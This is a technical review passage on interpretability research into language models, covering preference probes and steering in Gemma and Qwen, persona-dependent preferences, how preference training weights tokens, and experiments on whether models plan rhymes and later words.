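They need this check because a network can contain information it never uses. Suppose an early layer writes the same value into two places in the vector, and all later layers read only one of them. A probe fitted to the other place would predict the value perfectly, but altering that place would not affect the output.

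Steering can also mislead, because a large push along a direction may create vectors that no ordinary text would produce. A change in the output therefore shows that the direction can influence the model, but not whether the model normally relies on it. To test for reliance, researchers remove the direction and check whether the behaviour continues.

### How a probe result can be wrong

Even reading preferences from a network is easy to get wrong. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested whether small classifiers could tell from a model's vectors which of two replies a person had preferred. The model was Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped transformer that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The first version of the paper reported that a small neural network identified the preferred reply 95.2% of the time and a linear probe 84.5% of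 the time. The corrected figures are 64.7% and 61.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

The evaluator had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and the test always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin reran that test, the evaluator scored 94.9%, but it scored only 19.2% with the order swapped. The 64.7% comes from averaging its scores over both orders.

The linear probe had a different problem. For each pair of replies, its data had one row with the difference between their vectors and another with the sign reversed. Kirin split the data by row, so one row of a pair could be in the training set and the other in the test set. If a linear probe has no constant term, getting one row right guarantees getting the other right. A second version of the paper fixed this, but it cut off the ends of long conversations, the only place where the two replies differ. About 8% of the test pairs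 became identical and counted as errors, which made the new accuracy of 56.5% too low.

Kirin also withdrew the evidence for a claim that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies and not as a property of each one. A linear probe cannot decide this, because

*w* · (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = *w* · *x*₁ − *w* · *x*₂

so a probe that reads the difference is also scoring each reply separately. Small nonlinear networks could in principle tell the two apart. One that saw both replies together reached 65.6%, and one that scored them separately reached 64.9%, a gap too small to settle the matter.

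The remaining signal is faint but real, since picking the longer reply succeeds only 51.8% of the time. Post-training doesn't seem to account for much of it. The probe reached 55.5% on the base model and 56.5% on the Thinking model under the second version's flawed procedure, a difference that could be chance. Kirin did not test whether the model uses the signal when it writes. The labels also record what people preferred, which may differ from what a model would choose.

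### A probe for the model's own choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for models' own preferences, meaning only the options a model regularly picks. They showed two open models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, two tasks at a time and had each model choose one to carry out. The 6,000 tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, everyday instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that bring values into conflict.

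To turn the choices into numbers, they followed *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper by Mazeika and colleagues. The method gives every task a utility, which varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ with a spread σ. The chance of a choice is then

P(model picks task 1 over task 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. If both spreads are 1, a task whose average is higher by 1 wins 76% of the time, and one whose average is higher by 2 wins 92%. A program searches for the averages and spreads that make the observed choices most probable. As with the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, only the differences matter.

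Utilities can be fitted to anything that chooses fairly consistently, so they don't reveal how the network makes its choices. To investigate that, the researchers gave the model one task at a time and recorded the vector at the marker that closes the user's message, before the model had written any of its answer. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the task's utility from that vector. They used 4,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to set its regularisation, which keeps its coefficients small, and 1,000 for the final test.

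On the test tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual utility was about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen, where 1 is a perfect linear match. When the researchers trained the probe without one topic, such as coding or fiction, and then tested it on that topic, the correlation fell only to 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen.

The probe also separated true statements from false ones, although it wasn't fitted to do so. The average scores of the two groups were about 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and about 1.3 in Qwen.

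### Preference or subject matter

A correlation could be high simply because the probe recognises what a text is about. If a model usually picks stories over spreadsheets, for example, a probe that only recognises stories will predict its choices well. As a control, Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe to predict the same utilities from the vectors of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a separate text encoder that turns a text into a vector describing its content. The probes on the chat models' own vectors did better, and their lead grew on topics left out of the fitting.

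A stricter test keeps the task the same and changes the preference. The researchers took 500 harmful requests and a harmless version of each, and supplied prewritten answers that carried out every request. They recorded the probe's score at the end of each answer, with and without a prompt telling Gemma to play a cruel character who enjoys causing damage. The table shows the average score for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones.

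| Probe fitted on | No persona prompt | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's vectors | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder's vectors | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The direction fitted in Gemma gave harmless tasks higher scores by default but gave harmful tasks higher scores under the evil persona, although the researchers had fitted it without any persona prompt. The encoder's gap between harmless and harmful tasks shrank but did not reverse. Prompting Gemma with another persona, an AI that believes it has experiences of its own, also narrowed its gap without reversing it, so a persona prompt is not enough by itself to reverse the gap.

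Smaller edits also had the expected effects. When the researchers added "you adore cheese" or its opposite to the prompt, changes in the scores of cheese-related tasks closely tracked changes in the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95. In another test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or hated a subject. The task on that subject had the largest score change of 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

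The sign changed cleanly for harmful tasks only in Gemma, and only at the end of a ready-made answer. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in Gemma, the gap narrowed towards zero without crossing it. The encoder's scores also varied with the persona, and those for true and false statements reversed when a prompt demanded lies. The comparison therefore makes it unlikely that subject matter explains everything, but it can't completely separate preference from description, especially since fitting the encoder's probe to utilities may have made that probe partly sensitive to preference.

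### What happens when the direction changes

Gilg and colleagues then steered Gemma. In a prompt with two tasks, they added the preference vector to the layer 23 residual stream at every token of one task and subtracted it at every token of the other. The vector was at most 6% as long as the average vector at that layer. Across 150 pairs, each shown in both orders, Gemma chose a given task about 1% of the time when they subtracted the vector from that task and about 99% of the time when they added it. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

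Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one could stop Gemma from choosing it, but adding the vector did little to make Gemma choose it. The researchers suspect this is because most everyday tasks already score near the top. They chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, so they call the range exploratory, though that choice can't easily explain a change this large.

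Steering worked from about layer 17 to layer 26, earlier than layer 32, where the probe was most accurate. In another experiment, the researchers showed Gemma the same two tasks in the opposite order, recorded the vectors at the marker that closes the message, and copied them into the original run. Copying them at every layer reversed the choice in 57% of 9,611 cases. Copying them at a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, reversed more than half of the choices from layer 28 to layer 34, and had almost no effect again at layer 35. Gemma seems to evaluate the tasks in its middle layers, gather the result at the marker, and finish reading it from there by about layer 35.

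Some of the information that gathers at the marker is about a task's position. In a follow-up with 200 cases, copying reversed the choice about 84% of the time when the tasks stayed the same, and about 31% of the time when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks. To reverse the choice between unrelated tasks, the copied vector must have carried something like "the second one", whatever the second task was.

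When the researchers removed the preference vector's direction from every token's vector, Gemma made the same choice in 98 to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction left only 75 to 96% of choices the same. Adding the preference vector is therefore enough to control a choice, but Gemma can choose normally without it. Gilg and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the computation is spread over many other directions. They also consider that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter, though the larger effect of removing a random direction is hard to reconcile with this.

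Steering failed in Qwen, even though its probe was slightly more accurate than Gemma's. In a pilot with ten pairs, the same procedure moved Qwen's choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Pushes up to 40 times as strong did not produce an effect like Gemma's. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, and the researchers suggest that routing between experts may weaken steering along a single direction. Ten pairs are too few to establish why steering failed, but the result is an example of a property that researchers could read very accurately with a probe but could not use to control the model.

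### A direction is not a separate layer

A "preference vector" is a list of 5,376 numbers, one for each entry in Gemma's residual stream. The researchers calculated it from Gemma's vectors and choices, and it isn't stored in the model's file. The architecture has no preference module. The ordinary attention heads and feed-forward parts write information about preferences into the same 5,376 entries as information about the subject, the language, the grammar and everything else the model represents.

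The preference information builds up gradually across the layers. A probe at layer 2 already predicts utilities with a correlation of about 0.6, and accuracy rises smoothly to a plateau around layers 26 to 35. More than one direction can also be used to predict preferences. When Gilg and colleagues removed the first direction from the recorded vectors and fitted a new probe to what was left, the new probe predicted the test tasks almost as well, although it no longer worked on unfamiliar topics. They say explicitly that they claim only that such a direction exists, not that it is unique.

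The experiments also concern choices between tasks. Preference training rewards some answers to a request over others, but the preference vector scores the request itself, before Gemma writes an answer. Nobody has shown that Gemma's choice between "However" and "But", or between two opinions in reply to a question, depends on this vector. Since the steering results come from Gemma's tuned version, they don't show whether preference training created the vector or it already existed.

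Gilg and colleagues cite studies of other models that make it less likely that Gemma is a complete exception. In a 2025 paper, Lu, Song and Wang found a direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that controls choices in tasks about value, sentiment and truth. Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these affect what the model writes. Outsiders cannot repeat that experiment because Claude's weights are not public.

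### A preference between two wordings

A study of word order comes closer to ordinary writing. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, examined pairs such as "men and women", where both orders are correct but one is more common. They used 75 pairs of concepts in eight languages, 600 items in all, and counted both orders in large collections of web text. If one order occurs *n*₁ times and the other *n*₂ times, its share is

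(*n*₁ + 0.5) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 1)

where the added constants keep rare pairs from reaching exactly 0 or 1. With counts of 90 and 10, the share is 0.90. For the model's share, they multiplied the token probabilities for each order and divided the first order's product by the sum of both.

Six open models usually favoured the order more common in the text, but they matched the exact proportions less well. This fits training that rewards matching frequencies but achieves this only approximately.

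The researchers then fitted probes on Qwen3-4B to predict how one-sided each pair is, meaning how far its share lies from one half. The best probe, at layer 14, reached a rank correlation of 0.58 on unseen pairs. A probe using only about 12 of the vector's 2,560 entries still reached 0.52.

Steering along the direction moved the model's preferences closer to even. It lowered the probability of "men and women" in languages where the model favoured that order, and raised it in Turkish, where the model favoured the reverse. Little changed in Japanese and Chinese, where the model was almost certain from the start. Yang and colleagues conclude that the direction controls how strongly the model prefers an order, not which order it prefers. However, almost any disturbance might weaken a strong preference, and the main experiment didn't test a random direction for comparison, so this causal evidence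 is weaker than the evidence from Gemma.

A model can learn from text alone which of two phrases is more common, so finding a readable preference inside a tuned model does not prove that preference training put it there. Showing that requires comparing the model before and after the training.

### Comparing six training methods

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six training methods on three small open models in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. Three of these methods, PPO, DPO and GRPO, were described earlier. The other three are SimPO, which resembles DPO but needs no copy of the starting model; ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning; and KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad.

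At each layer, they fitted a linear probe to tell preferred answers from rejected ones, and kept the layer where the probe was most accurate. The first three columns of the table show the probe's accuracy. The last column shows how well the trained Llama model answered questions from MT-Bench, a general test of chat ability, as judged by GPT-5.4-mini.

| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Llama's MT-Bench score |
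|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% | 6.33 |
| PPO | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% | 6.23 |
| SimPO | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% | 6.62 |
| DPO | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% | 6.45 |
| ORPO | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% | 2.12 |
| GRPO | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% | 6.36 |
| KTO | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% | 6.31 |

KTO and GRPO made people's preferences easier for a probe to read from the vectors, PPO and SimPO made little difference, and DPO and ORPO made them harder to read in two of the three models. But higher probe accuracy did not mean better answers. In Llama, KTO raised the probe's accuracy by more than 11 points without improving the answers, while DPO lowered it and the answers became slightly better. ORPO badly damaged the model, yet the probe was still right nearly 79% of the time.

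To see what had changed, the researchers used crosscoders. A crosscoder approximates the vectors of two models as sums of a limited number of features from a shared dictionary. Each feature has one vector for the starting model and another for the trained one. Comparing the lengths of these two vectors shows whether training strengthened the feature, weakened it or confined it to one model:

trained model's share = length in trained model / (length in starting model + length in trained model)

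A share near 0.5 means both models have the feature at similar strength. The angle between the two vectors shows whether the feature now points in a different direction.

Most features remained shared under all six methods, though DPO changed the direction of many of them and ORPO weakened many. The pattern also depended on the model, with SmolLM3 keeping most of its original features and Qwen3 gaining more new ones. Sinha and colleagues conclude that preference training does not correspond to a single internal change, and that claims about a method's internal effects must be specific to a model and layer.

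Their study supports a modest version of that conclusion. All three models had already been through post-training, so none of the comparisons starts from a true base model. The researchers also used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the attention layers, instead of updating all the parameters. They ran no steering or removal tests, so it is unknown whether the features affect the answers. By the end of training, about 95% of the features in the crosscoders' dictionaries no longer responded to any input, so the comparison relies on the remaining 5% or so.

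The probe accuracies may also be unreliable. Each pair gave the probe two rows with opposite signs, as in the first version of Kirin's paper, and the description of the method includes no rule for keeping both rows together in either the training set or the test set. If some pairs were divided between the sets, the accuracies are too high, possibly by different amounts for different methods. The researchers also drew the test pairs from the version of the dataset that suited each training method. KTO's version consists of separately labelled answers, so part of its lead may come from different test material.

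### Whether training selects a persona

Gemma's preference scores depended on the character described in the prompt. This is relevant to the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues' argument that post-training refines one character, the Assistant, among the many that a model has learned to simulate. They compare the network to an actor or author. On this account, a tuned model's preferences belong to the Assistant, and the network computes them as it would any other character's.

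Some of the supporting evidence is anecdotal. Assistants seem to express frustration when a task goes badly, although nobody explicitly trained them to. Claude once told Anthropic employees that it would deliver snacks in person "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie", according to Anthropic's summary of the account. Developers are unlikely to have rewarded that sentence, but a human character might well say it. A model that had only picked up common phrases might also say it. The prompting test by Lin and colleagues is stronger evidence that base models can already portray an assistant.

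Gilg and colleagues tested whether different personas share any of the mechanisms behind their preferences. If each persona had its own, a probe fitted to the Assistant could predict another persona's choices only to the extent that the two personas' preferences agreed. They measured utilities for Gemma's default Assistant and for six prompted personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's. But when they applied the Assistant's probe to vectors recorded under the evil prompt, its predictions correlated at +0.24 with the evil persona's utilities, which is weak but has the right sign. In all 42 combinations of one persona's probe with another persona's choices, the probe did better than the agreement between the two personas would explain.

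Steering carried over more strongly. The Assistant's direction moved the choices of the six prompted personas from about 5% to about 95% on average. It could make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, so the direction does more than increase obedience to the persona prompt. When the model gave free-form answers about itself under the evil prompt, positive steering raised a judge's rating of evilness from 3.14 to 4.9. Without a persona prompt, the rating stayed at the bottom of the scale. The direction seems to represent whatever the current persona prefers.

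The researchers also looked for a fixed set of preferences behind all the personas, which one might expect if a single hidden agent were playing every part, but found no clear sign of one. Each probe leaned towards the persona they had fitted it on, and what was left resembled several personas about equally.

However, post-training changes the model's parameters, which prompting does not, so personas created by training are a better test of the account. The results of such tests conflict. For eleven characters that other researchers had trained into Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted on the original tuned model again predicted preferences better than the baseline. But when Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic character into Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe fitted on the Assistant failed to predict the sadist's preferences (correlation −0.10), and the probe fitted on the sadist failed to predict the Assistant's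 (+0.05). Each probe predicted its own character's preferences well (0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist). Training may therefore have built a partly new set of preferences instead of selecting an existing one. The two experiments differ in the model, its size and the training, any of which could explain the disagreement.

None of the persona experiments includes a base model, so they can't show that the Assistant's preferences existed before post-training. The account may also fit some kinds of training better than others. Marks and colleagues ask whether models will stay persona-like as developers do more reinforcement learning, and a reader who replied to them called this question especially important. A reward for a correct proof or a working program doesn't depend on which character produced it, so long enough training could favour any computation that earns the reward, including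 one that resembles no character in the training text.

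## Whether the model takes account of later words

A language model ordinarily generates one token at a time, but the computation behind each token may also take account of later words, just as someone who types one letter at a time may already have the whole sentence in mind. The common description of a language model as looking only one word ahead confuses how many tokens it produces at each step with what the computation takes into account.

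The difference matters for preferences because preference training rewards whole answers. A reward for a finished answer can sensibly guide the choice of its first word only if that word's probability depends on what is likely to follow.

### Why the next token depends on later ones

After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word is probably "a" or "an", and the right choice depends on the noun that follows. If the text would continue with "an accountant" 60% of the time, "an auditor" 20% and "a bookkeeper" 20%, the correct probability of "an" is 0.8, the sum over the continuations that begin with it. A network with no information about the noun would have to rely on how common the two articles are in general, and "a" is far more common. Its training loss would be higher, so training favours a network that has some information about the noun by the time it reaches "is".

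The loss on one token also affects how the network computes vectors at earlier positions. Attention at the twentieth token takes in vectors from the first nineteen, so training can lower the loss on the twenty-first token by adjusting the parameters that produced those vectors. The network can therefore learn to compute something that becomes useful only several words later. The vectors stay the same as the text grows, because each position takes in only earlier positions. Anything the network computes at the end of a line of verse remains available throughout the next line.

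In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences like the one about financial records. All five chose "a" more than 80% of the time when it was correct, but only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did so for "an". The two smallest always wrote "a" when "an" was correct.

The researchers used transcoders to look inside the models. These are auxiliary networks that approximate the output of a feed-forward part as a sum of a few features. Each feature should respond to one recognisable concept. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were already active at "is". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely in sentences the model had completed correctly. In sentences where models had failed, multiplying the features by five made "an" more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting random features did not help.

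The feature for "accountant" must influence the choice of article mostly through other features, including some that promote the articles, because the results were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed. That left only the feature's direct effect on the article's logit, which could arise if the vector for "accountant" resembles the one for "an". Models also used features for the number 1 to choose "is" over "are" before "1 dog". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could often do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

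### How a reward for an answer becomes a weight for each token

In the earlier example of preference training, answers A, B and C had rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and at β = 1 their probabilities went from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. Suppose A and C both begin with "The", while B begins with "It". Training then lowers the probability of "The" as the first word from 0.75 (0.70 + 0.05) to about 0.61 (0.40 + 0.21).

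"The" becomes less likely even though it is the only way to reach C, the answer with the highest reward. The reason is that it usually leads to A, which has the lowest. The weight on a first token is the average of exp(reward/β) over everything that can follow it, using the starting model's probabilities:

weight of "The" = (0.70 × 1 + 0.05 × 7.389) / 0.75 = 1.426

weight of "It" = 2.718

Multiplying the starting probabilities by these weights gives 1.070 and 0.680. Dividing each by their sum, 1.749, gives 0.61 and 0.39. The second step works the same way. After "The", the starting model continues towards A 93% of the time and towards C 7%, while the ideal tuned model continues towards A 65% of the time and towards C 35%.

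The general rule needs a weight *W* for every partial text. Let *s* be the text so far and *s* + *v* the same text with token *v* added:

W(finished answer) = exp(reward/β)

W(*s*) = sum over all tokens *v* of P₀(*v* | *s*) × W(*s* + *v*)

P(*v* | *s*) = P₀(*v* | *s*) × W(*s* + *v*) / W(*s*)

This recursion runs backwards from finished answers to the first token. Multiplying the token probabilities along an answer cancels each intermediate W, which appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. W at the start of the answer is Z, so the product is P₀ × exp(reward/β) / Z, the formula for the whole answer.

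W gives good outcomes more influence than a plain average would. The average reward after "The" is 0.13, which would correspond to a weight of 1.14 instead of 1.43. As β falls, the same preference gets stronger and the best outcome gains influence, so a token's probability can fall and then rise. The probability of "The" is 0.67 at β = 2, 0.61 at β = 1 and 0.65 at β = 0.5, where C's high reward begins to dominate.

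The recursion adds log W(*s* + *v*) to the starting model's logit for each token *v*. If all the plausible next tokens lead to equally good answers, the additions are equal and the probabilities stay the same. This may partly explain why tuning leaves most positions in an answer almost unchanged and alters a few strongly.

### Scoring whole answers with a next-token model

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) works out this relation in general. An energy-based model gives each complete answer a single score and makes the answer's probability proportional to *e* raised to that score. The ideal tuned model is an example, with log P₀ + reward/β as the score. An autoregressive model is the ordinary kind, which gives probabilities for one token at a time.

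Blondel and colleagues prove that, for answers up to a fixed maximum length, a model that scores whole answers can be converted into an autoregressive model, which writes one token at a time, and vice versa, without changing the probability of any answer. In the autoregressive version, each token's logit is an immediate score plus the value of everything that could follow. Writing one token at a time therefore doesn't prevent a model from ranking whole answers correctly.

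The proof concerns functions that can take any value, but real networks are more limited. Converting an energy-based model exactly requires a sum over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. A trained network must estimate the result in one forward pass, using only the text so far. Blondel and colleagues show that if every logit is within ε of its ideal value, the KL divergence between the two models is at most 2*T*ε, where *T* is the maximum length. For 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, that limit is 10, which guarantees little. Their experiments used artificial models small enough to calculate the sums exactly.

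Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that the next-token training objective is short-sighted and makes models fail at planning. Blondel and colleagues reply that the objective's best solution does take future tokens into account, so failures must come from the difficulty of reaching that solution. Their argument doesn't show how far ahead any particular trained network plans.

A correct weight does not prove that a network represents the later words when it runs. If answers that open with "The" usually scored badly in training, the network may have learned to make "The" less likely in that context. Training used the finished answers and their rewards, so the parameters can reflect what usually follows without the network computing it again. Finding out whether the network already represents a later word requires experiments on the network itself.

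### The "rabbit" experiment

Rhyming couplets suit such experiments because the rhyme restricts the last word of the second line long before the model reaches it. The model could write the line freely and look for a rhyme at the end, or choose a rhyming word first and write a line that leads to it.

The Anthropic study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. After the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using a transcoder with 30 million features, the researchers found that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. They had expected the model to improvise.

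When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line ended in "habit" instead. The words before it changed too, because the comparison "like a" suits a rabbit better than a habit. They then suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", which doesn't rhyme, at one position at a time. The ending changed only when they did this at the line break. In a test on 25 randomly chosen poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. For example, a couplet about moonlight whose second line had ended in "night" now ended "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

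This is good evidence of planning in that model, but it doesn't show how often the model plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned the words. The suppression results are more informative than the 70% figure because they involve features that were active without steering. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because neither the model nor the transcoder is public.

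### Reading a rhyme and using it

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same thing in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first fitted probes to predict the next line's rhyme word from the vector at the line break, on average eight tokens before that word. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes at the first word of the new line. In ordinary prose, probes predicting the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from overall word frequencies. The vectors at the line break therefore contained information about the rhyme that vectors in ordinary prose did not contain about later words.

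To find out whether the models used it, the researchers ran pairs of prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied vectors from one run into the other and counted how often the new second line rhymed with the word from the other prompt. The table shows the results of copying the vectors from all layers at one position.

| Model | Copied at the last word of line 1 | Copied at the line break |
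|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the vector at the line break. In that model, information about the rhyme moves from the line's last word to the line break at around layer 30, and Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. The other models also had readable information about the rhyme at the line break, but they used the rhyming word to produce a rhyme. The contrast within the table is large, but the exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each.

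Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, had reported a much more general result in January. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ick" and "-ain", they averaged the vectors over many first lines with each ending and subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference at the last word of a new first line changed the rhyme of the second line in every model. They conclude that planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters.

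The results of the two studies agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues also steered at the line break, where the effect was pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2, so they found only one exception partly because of the models they chose. The researchers disagree about whether an effect at the last word of the first line counts as planning. Changing the vector at "sick" to resemble the one at "pain" is rather like changing the word in the prompt. A model that improvised its rhyme would respond too, since it also has to use the first line to find one.

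### What each definition of planning demands

Maar and colleagues have a second kind of evidence that doesn't depend on where they steered. If a model prepares for a rhyme, the words before it should already make that rhyme more likely. To test this, they removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word again. Although nothing left in the prompt called for a rhyme, in every model the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. Steering also changed the middle of lines. One line about a brick house had continued "enduring every trick", but after steering towards "-ain" it continued "enduring sun and rain".

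Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard. The model must represent a particular later word or concept, and that representation must cause the model to write it, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that lead up to that word or concept, which they call backward planning. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might already represent "Austin" at "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". This would not be backward planning, because the word "is" doesn't depend on which city comes next.

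By this standard, the Qwen-3 models did little planning in verse. Given 985 first lines, the larger models found a correct rhyme more than half the time, and their features tracked the required sound and the approaching end of the line. But Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that a chosen rhyme word shaped the words before it. When they steered the models towards particular words in prose, they found both kinds of planning, which increased with model size, though forward planning developed faster.

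The two studies' results for Qwen can both be right, because a model could lean towards a sound without having settled on a word. Maar and colleagues measured a tendency over a thousand couplets per condition, and a slight preference for words that often come before "-ain" words would be enough to produce it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that represent one chosen word and cause the words before it.

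Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, also require an effect on the words in between. They count a feature as evidence of planning only if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one later token and removes the planned word from the output. They gave Gemma-2-2B the couplet about the carrot, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met the conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the final step, so the model had improvised the rhyme.

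The same model sometimes did plan when it wrote code. In one task it had to sort pairs by their second element, which in Python requires the index 1 near the end of the instruction. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote a comma eight tokens earlier. With the feature suppressed, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma, never reached the "1" and failed the task. It improvised in other tasks, and sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next, so it makes little sense to classify a whole model as a planner or an improviser.

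The newest test supports the view that small models don't store a rhyme at the line break. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the steering results from Claude on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding features for a rhyme word affected the rhyme only when they were added at the end of the prompt, right before the model had to write the rhyme. When the features were added at the line break, the word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme six words later stayed the same.

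This could have happened because Jacopin selected features that directly promote a word, which may differ from features that represent a plan. A further test avoided this problem by replacing the entire vector at the line break, at every layer, with one from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin concludes that this limits how far the finding from Claude extends, not that it refutes the finding. That seems right, because the models tested are much smaller than Claude.

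Much of the conflict therefore comes from differences in models and definitions. Open models of every size tested take some account of a coming rhyme. The evidence that a model chooses a particular word in advance and builds a line towards it is much narrower, and for verse it comes mainly from work on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Whether tuned models also steer towards outcomes

Some people think that a base model plans only as far as planning improves its predictions, while a tuned model also steers towards outcomes that earned a reward in training. They point to chatbots that begin an unrhymed poem as requested and then start rhyming, or begin an offensive joke and turn it into a lecture. A base model would be more likely to finish the poem and continue with text that might follow it on a web page.

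In the recursion, a base model should weight a continuation only by its probability, while a reward-trained model should also weight it by its reward. If rhymed poems earned higher rewards, tokens that lead back to rhyme gain weight at every point, including halfway through a poem. The anecdotes don't prove that this is the cause, because a model that had only learned that assistants' poems usually rhyme might drift back to rhyme in the same way. The training data of recent base models includes many such poems.

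The experiments support the part of this view that concerns base models. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme at the line break in both the base and the tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, so tuning did not create that mechanism. Nainani and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B on programming tasks that the tuned one could solve. The base model handled the steps that required only improvisation. It also planned, but it did worse on the steps that involved planning. They conclude that tuning refines planning that already exists.

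Tuned models also generally had higher planning scores in the study by Maar and colleagues, but this may mean only that they are better at rhyming, because all the scores rose with rhyming ability. The evidence for steering towards rewarded outcomes has a larger gap, because the task itself set the goal in all these experiments, whether a rhyme, a grammatical sentence or working code. To test for steering, researchers would need to choose an outcome that training had rewarded but the prompt did not call for, then check whether the tuned model represents it early and the base model does not.

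### Training with explicit lookahead

Some researchers add lookahead deliberately. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) lets the network attend to possible continuations before it predicts the next token. On several tasks, this network beat ordinary transformers that had more parameters. The paper also suggests training an energy-based model first and then teaching an autoregressive model to imitate it. Blondel and colleagues later describe reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in the same way.

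Multi-token prediction trains a network to predict several future tokens at each position instead of one. DeepSeek uses extra modules for this and discards them when the model runs, so users get a standard next-token predictor. Other versions still predict several tokens at run time to generate text faster. *Your LLM Knows the Future*, from Apple, reports that fine-tuning existing models to do this made them write code and mathematics nearly five times as fast without a loss of quality.

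In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) train a model on whole passages that it generates. They adjust the model until statistics of these passages match those of reference texts. In their experiments, this method was as accurate as RLVR without using a reward or a checking program.

Another method from Apple uses extra computation to look ahead while the model writes. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for this with a small Sudoku in which the first blank could be 1 or 3. A later blank can only be 3, so the first must be 1, but a model that fills in the blanks in order has to choose before it reaches the later one. At selected positions, the paper's model therefore feeds its final vector back in as if it were another token, and repeats this for several hidden steps before it writes a visible token. Training compares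 these hidden steps with the true next tokens. The steps can attend to one another in both directions, so information about the later blank can affect the first.

| Training | 4×4 Sudoku | 9×9 Sudoku | ProsQA (logic questions) | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token prediction | 78.0% | 12.5% | 80.5% | 18.5% |
| Extra blank tokens | 86.0% | 12.5% | 82.5% | 19.5% |
| Hidden lookahead | 93.5% | 35.5% | 91.8% | 21.5% |

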